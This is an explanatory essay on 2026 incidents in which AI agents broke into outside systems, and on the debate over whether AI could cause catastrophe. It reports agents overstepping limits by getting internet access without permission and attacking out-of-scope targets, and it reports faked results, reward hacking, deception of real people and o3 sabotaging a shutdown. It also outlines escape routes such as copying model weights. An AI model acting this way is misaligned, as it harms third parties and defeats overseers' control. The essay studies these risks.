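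OpenAI's own tests, however, found that Astra behaved better than Sol. Socket reports that in one OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol had an out-of-scope rate of 48% and Astra a rate of 0%. OpenAI also says that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive actions in realistic office work. These results may be compatible with AISI's. AISI's figures count completed attacks, so a model that started fewer attacks but finished more of them would look worse on AISI's test and better on OpenAI's. Or OpenAI may have trained Astra to behave well in situations like those in its own test, and this did not carry over to AISI's.

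These incidents are the best documented, but there are others. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already recorded 44 incidents involving the leading companies' agents. In some, an agent escaped from a test, and in others, it did something its user had not wanted or faked a result. Faking a result is much less serious than breaking into a company, so the total is a poor measure of how much damage agents do.

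### Did people cause all this?

Michael Hiltzik of the Los Angeles Times argues that the agents never left human control, because people had encouraged their behaviour and then stopped watching. He cites Michael Vermeer, a security specialist at the RAND Corporation, who also thinks people should worry about the humans and not the machines. Melanie Mitchell likewise blames the people who failed to build safe tests.

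Much in OpenAI's record supports this objection. In late May, its staff noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alarm led them to an ExploitGym run in which agents were doing the same, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents overloaded the shared software service until it failed. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July, before the leaders responsible had understood what the message board was for. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these failures prominently. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

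| Incident | What people chose or got wrong | What the agents did beyond that | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Filters off, impossible tasks, no monitoring of the agents' reasoning, missed alarms | Used unknown flaws to get past a barrier that was meant to hold them | OpenAI; the victim and outside investigators confirmed parts |
| Anthropic's three victims | Internet left open by mistake, models told it was closed | Carried on in four of the six runs after recognising a real system | Anthropic, working with Irregular |
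| AISI's 122 runs | Internet open and filters off on purpose, some tasks set up wrongly | Deceived real people, in some runs when the intended solution was available | AISI, about its own test |
| AISI's simulation with Astra | Filters off on purpose | Attacked simulated targets that were outside the task | AISI |

All four cases therefore depended on human choices, and the three that reached real systems also involved mistakes. But the objection is about who is to blame, and software can be dangerous even when people are to blame for the harm it does. A shopkeeper who stores petrol beside a heater is to blame for the fire, but the petrol is still a hazard. Similarly, OpenAI can be entirely to blame for the break-in at Hugging Face, and its agents can still be a hazard that a more careful company would also have to contain.

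AISI ran nearly the same test on seven models, which helps separate the hazard posed by a model from the mistake in the test's setup. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and in 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The other five models took no such action in 44 runs combined. If they had been as prone to it as Mythos 5, the chance of 44 clean runs would be far below one in a thousand. At Sol's rate, the chance would be about 28%, so the runs are not evidence enough that these models were safer than Sol. The open internet and the missing filters were not enough to cause the behaviour, and the choice of model mattered a great deal. AISI adds that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models and was too slow to reconsider.

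In other cases, nobody had told the agent to hack. On 8 May, two months before the break-in, an OpenAI model in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using files that it could not reach. It tried to trick the shared software service into giving it internet access, but failed. Another model had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice website that offered no way to set the time. It took complete control of the computer and changed the time itself. This counted as success, so the training rewarded it.

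These episodes harmed nobody, and the only source for them is OpenAI's technical report. But they are hard to explain as the result of OpenAI telling its agents to attack things. The behaviour may have come from training, since OpenAI found that such probing became more common during it. That too was a human error, but switching a filter back on would not have fixed it. CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports OpenAI's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security had.

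Hiltzik has a stronger argument if he means that people can greatly reduce the danger. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they had the instructions and controls it uses for customers. Anthropic says that its usual safeguards would have blocked what Claude did. Both claims come from the companies, and OpenAI calls its experiments preliminary, but the claims are consistent with AISI's observation that there is no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

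Safeguards that make agents a hundred times less likely to attack may still not be enough when there are many agents. Suppose that without safeguards, one agent in 100 would attack a system, and with them, one in 10,000 would. Among 10,000 agents, the expected number of attackers falls from 100 to one. If the agents act independently, there is still a 63% chance that at least one will attack. At OpenAI, a single message from one agent was enough to start the board that 1,200 agents eventually used.

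The safeguards will also sometimes be off. Testers remove them to learn what a model can do, and anyone with an open-weight model can remove them permanently. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon. Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead.

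OpenAI now plans for both misuse by criminals and unauthorised action by the model, which its *Path to Astra* lists as routes to severe harm. AISI has decided to restrict internet access by default, watch its tests as they run, and check that the tasks can be solved. These remedies follow from Hiltzik's argument, and they are necessary only because the software will look for a way through, whereas a word processor with the same open connection would have done nothing. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow because it depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

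## Do the break-ins of 2026 show that AI could cause a catastrophe?

The break-ins of 2026 affected a handful of organisations for a short time, while the largest warnings concern the whole internet or all of humanity. Dario Amodei thinks every AI company should act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it, but he grants that "no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal" (quoted in Tom's Guide, *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*). The incidents show that agents can break into computers nobody told them to attack, but they would have to do much more than that to cause a catastrophe.

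### What an agent would still have to do

To keep running when its operators want to stop it, an AI agent needs computers they cannot take away. Hijacked home routers can send junk traffic, but they can't run a frontier model, which needs specialised chips with a lot of memory. The agent would have to copy the model's parameters to a data centre and run there unnoticed. AISI tested models on parts of this task in April 2025 with a benchmark called RepliBench. The best models could rent cloud computers and copy parameters out of weakly protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. Models have become much better at hacking since then, so the results probably understate what they can do now. In the Hugging Face break-in, however, the agents still depended on OpenAI's machines, and the attack faded as their runs ended.

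The evidence that models resist shutdown is weaker than it first looked. In 2025 Palisade Research gave models maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then told the models they tested that the shutdown took priority over the problems, and the resistance disappeared. Much of it had apparently come from conflicting instructions. Editing a file in a test is also much easier than finding a way to keep running when an operator can cut the power.

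Software has caused limited physical harm before. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. Nuclear weapons are harder to reach. Heidy Khlaaf told Scripps News that nuclear facilities are disconnected from the public internet, and that somebody had to carry Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, inside on a USB drive. Eric Xing adds that instructions for chemical weapons are already public, but the weapons are rare because governments control the materials. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies that a much more capable AI could trick a person into making and releasing a virus. The closest evidence from 2026 is the agent that invented several people to press a software maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer refused.

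Human defences had a mixed record in 2026. OpenAI missed alarms for weeks, and two of Anthropic's victims noticed nothing. But Hugging Face detected its own intrusion and told the public within days. A catastrophe would require defenders in many places to keep failing after they learned of the attack.

### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

Some researchers expect an advanced AI to attempt these steps whatever its developers built it to do. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous without special precautions. It would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Like Stuart Russell's coffee robot, it can't achieve its goal once it is off, and more computing power would help it win more games.

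Nick Bostrom developed the argument, which he called instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that an AI with almost any final goal would find it useful to stay in operation, keep the same goals, become more capable and acquire resources. He added that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal, so a very intelligent machine might not care about people. Franzen disagrees because he thinks an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. But an AI could understand why people value human life and still not value it, as some intelligent criminals do.

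A simple calculation shows why the argument appeals to mathematicians. Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and choose among nine other outcomes, and its goal gives each of the ten outcomes a random value. Shutting down is the best outcome for only 10% of possible goals, so for the other 90% the agent does better by staying on. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021.

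Their theorems are about agents that always make the best choice, and Turner has since warned against treating them as evidence about the models that companies train. The theorems also assume random goals, which is not how developers choose them. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow also assumed random goals in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) and confirmed only part of Bostrom's list. His agents tended to preserve their goals and keep their options open, but he found no general tendency to gather resources.

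In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that training is unlikely to produce goals alien to people. They reason that evolution could shape human brains only through genes, while training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly, so developers should mostly get what they train for. They also expect AI to gain power gradually, which would leave time to find and fix problems, as engineers did with cars and planes. They run a company that aims to automate all work, so they would lose a great deal if governments stopped AI, while the people they criticise, at MIRI, depend on donors who fear AI.

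Even Amodei rejects the strongest version of the argument, objecting in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it assumes an AI "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". A participant in the LessWrong discussion *On the Adolescence of Technology* replies that the argument's proponents argue for this at length rather than assuming it.

The break-ins support the modest version. OpenAI's agents were pursuing a test score, and they acquired internet access, passwords and control of servers because these seemed useful. But some of them ruined their own chances to help the others, which does not look like self-preservation. The evidence on gradual progress is also mixed. OpenAI discovered the behaviour while people could still contain it, as Barnett and his co-authors would expect, but its staff had seen early signs in May and had not fixed the problem by July.

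### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer of RAND worked with an engineer and a mathematician to find out whether an AI that was trying to kill everyone could succeed. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then looked for one that would prove them wrong. They did not ask whether an AI would try, and they did not estimate a probability. Vermeer describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the full study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The team examined three routes:

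- **Nuclear war:** They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all the farmland.
- **Pathogens:** They could not rule this route out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.
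- **Climate manipulation:** They judged this a true extinction threat. Some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons would make the Earth uninhabitable. However, it was unclear how an AI would bring this about without anyone noticing.

An AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the objective of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and a way to keep running after the people who maintain it died. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to cause, but that it is "not absurd" to say AI could do it. Michael Hiltzik goes further in his Los Angeles Times column, claiming that the team thought it should probably rule extinction out.

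The study's strict definition of success limits what it can show about other disasters. A pathogen that killed 99% of people would be far worse than any disaster in recorded history, but it would not count as extinction because about 83 million people would survive. The team also concluded that extinction was plausible only if somebody intended it, whereas Nate Soares of MIRI expects it as a side effect. He told Scripps News that if escaped AIs had any goal that more computers would help with, and no reason to keep the planet habitable for people, they would change it until people could not survive.

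Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an AI already in control of the world could take as long as it needed to kill everyone. That is a reasonable criticism of any calculation that depends on speed. But the objection assumes that humanity has already lost control permanently, which the RAND team did not try to assess and the break-ins do not show.

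### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists, doubt that people would let an AI get that far. In *AI as Normal Technology* they distinguish what a model can do from the power people give it. Organisations usually adopt technology slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and they would test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. A system that badly misunderstood its instructions should fail those tests. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend familiar protections, such as giving each program only the access it needs, monitoring it, and installing circuit breakers that can cut it off.

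The break-in at Hugging Face is partly a counterexample, because the agents obtained access that nobody had given them. But OpenAI had neglected several of the protections Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, so the failure does not show that such protections are useless.

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published an article in the magazine Asterisk with Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who had forecast a rapid takeover by AI in *AI 2027*. The two sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could match people at essentially all mental work, and that a system that could do this in the near future would not be normal. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems. Much of their remaining disagreement is about how soon such a system will exist and how quickly it would change the world.

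### Where the 10% comes from

Evan Hubinger's estimate of a greater than 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade is a personal judgement. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that he also said Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under human control. His estimate therefore seems to depend on superintelligence arriving soon, nobody finding a reliable way to control it, and everyone dying as a result.

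Suppose someone gives these three steps probabilities of 50%, 40% and 50%, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The probability of all three is then 10%. A more sceptical person who chose 20%, 20% and 10% would get 0.4%. Neither has data that could settle any of the three numbers. Vermeer criticises this kind of weakness when he says that extinction estimates are "better understood as prophecies" than as forecasts, because they all involve untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction.

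Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, points to the spread of published estimates. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gives her examples:

| Who estimated | Outcome | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine expert forecasters | AI kills most of humanity | 2200 | 30.5% |
| A study with 89 superforecasters | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| The same study | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 2.1% |

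Superforecasters are people with unusually good records of prediction. Véliz thinks their figures are probably closer to the truth, but says the disagreement shows that "we are clueless". The estimates differ partly because they cover different outcomes and dates. The superforecasters also made theirs in 2022, and have since proved too cautious about AI's progress. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July. This weakens the case for preferring their numbers, though they could still be right about extinction.

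Geoffrey Hinton has himself given 10% to 20%, yet he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The expert survey's median of 10% is also based on guesses, however many people answered. Hubinger's number is best read as a sign that he takes extinction seriously and cannot rule it out. It cannot support a conclusion that would change if the number were 1%.

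The International AI Safety Report 2026 has a firmer basis, because it reviews published research on what models can do. According to Axios, it concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. But the report came out in February, before Mythos Preview and the summer's break-ins, so that conclusion applies to older models. It is also compatible with Hubinger's estimate, which covers systems that do not exist yet.

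### Could a swarm take over the internet?

Amodei's September forecast about a botnet is easier to test than Hubinger's. He described what a swarm like the one at Hugging Face might be able to do to the internet within 6 to 12 months, but did not say it would happen. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) reports his view that a delay of a year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

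In his forecast, Amodei takes the misalignment of the agents in the Hugging Face incident as given and assumes that later agents will be more capable. The assumption that they will get better at hacking is well supported. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it will grow by a factor of about 2.4 in 6 months and about 6 in 12. But nobody knows how long a task taking over the internet would be, so this growth does not show that agents will be able to do it by then.

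*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that security experts doubt agents could do this. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks that use different software, and a flaw in one product gives an attacker no access to machines that don't run it. A swarm of agents would need many flaws at once, and would have to keep finding new ones as defenders fixed the old ones. Mythos found flaws in every major operating system and browser, which makes it more plausible that a swarm could have many flaws at once.

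A very large botnet is much more plausible than control of everything. The Conficker worm appeared in 2008, infected millions of computers and was still on hundreds of thousands of them in 2015, even though it had no ability to develop new methods. Amodei's figure of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage is at least twenty times the White House's estimate for NotPetya. Damage on that scale would be extraordinary, but an attack could cause it without reaching every network if it disabled enough banks, hospitals and power companies for long enough.

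### Serious cyberattacks without extinction

A large cyberattack requires fewer steps than a permanent loss of control over AI or human extinction, so a reader can think the cyberattack likely and the other two very unlikely without contradiction.

| What would have to be true | Large cyberattack | Permanent loss of control | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can break into many important systems | Yes | Probably | Probably |
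| Operators cannot switch the agents off | Not if the damage is fast | Yes | Yes, until everyone is dead |
| AI can cause physical harm on a huge scale | No | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Human defences fail | For hours or days | Permanently | Everywhere |
| The AI is trying to kill everyone | No | No | Yes, according to Vermeer's team; no, according to Soares |

Several people who reject the extinction story accept the danger of attacks. Philip Ball, whose article in Prospect is titled "We're all going to die, but not from AI", warns that malicious people could use AI to disrupt essential internet resources. Sumner (2026), in *Five levels of AI doom for non-AI doomers*, is contemptuous of AI executives but thinks their products could cause a worldwide disaster. Barnett and his co-authors think the most plausible risks are those with precedents in existing systems, such as reward hacking, in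 which a model finds an unintended way to get a high score. They wrote that eight months before OpenAI's agents attacked another company because of a test score.

Governments and companies can prepare for such attacks without first agreeing on the chance of extinction. In 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London modelled a hypothetical attack on a major payments system and estimated that it would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. That attack did not require a superintelligence. A bank that repaired its software and kept offline backups would be better protected against either a criminal or an AI agent trying to raise its score.
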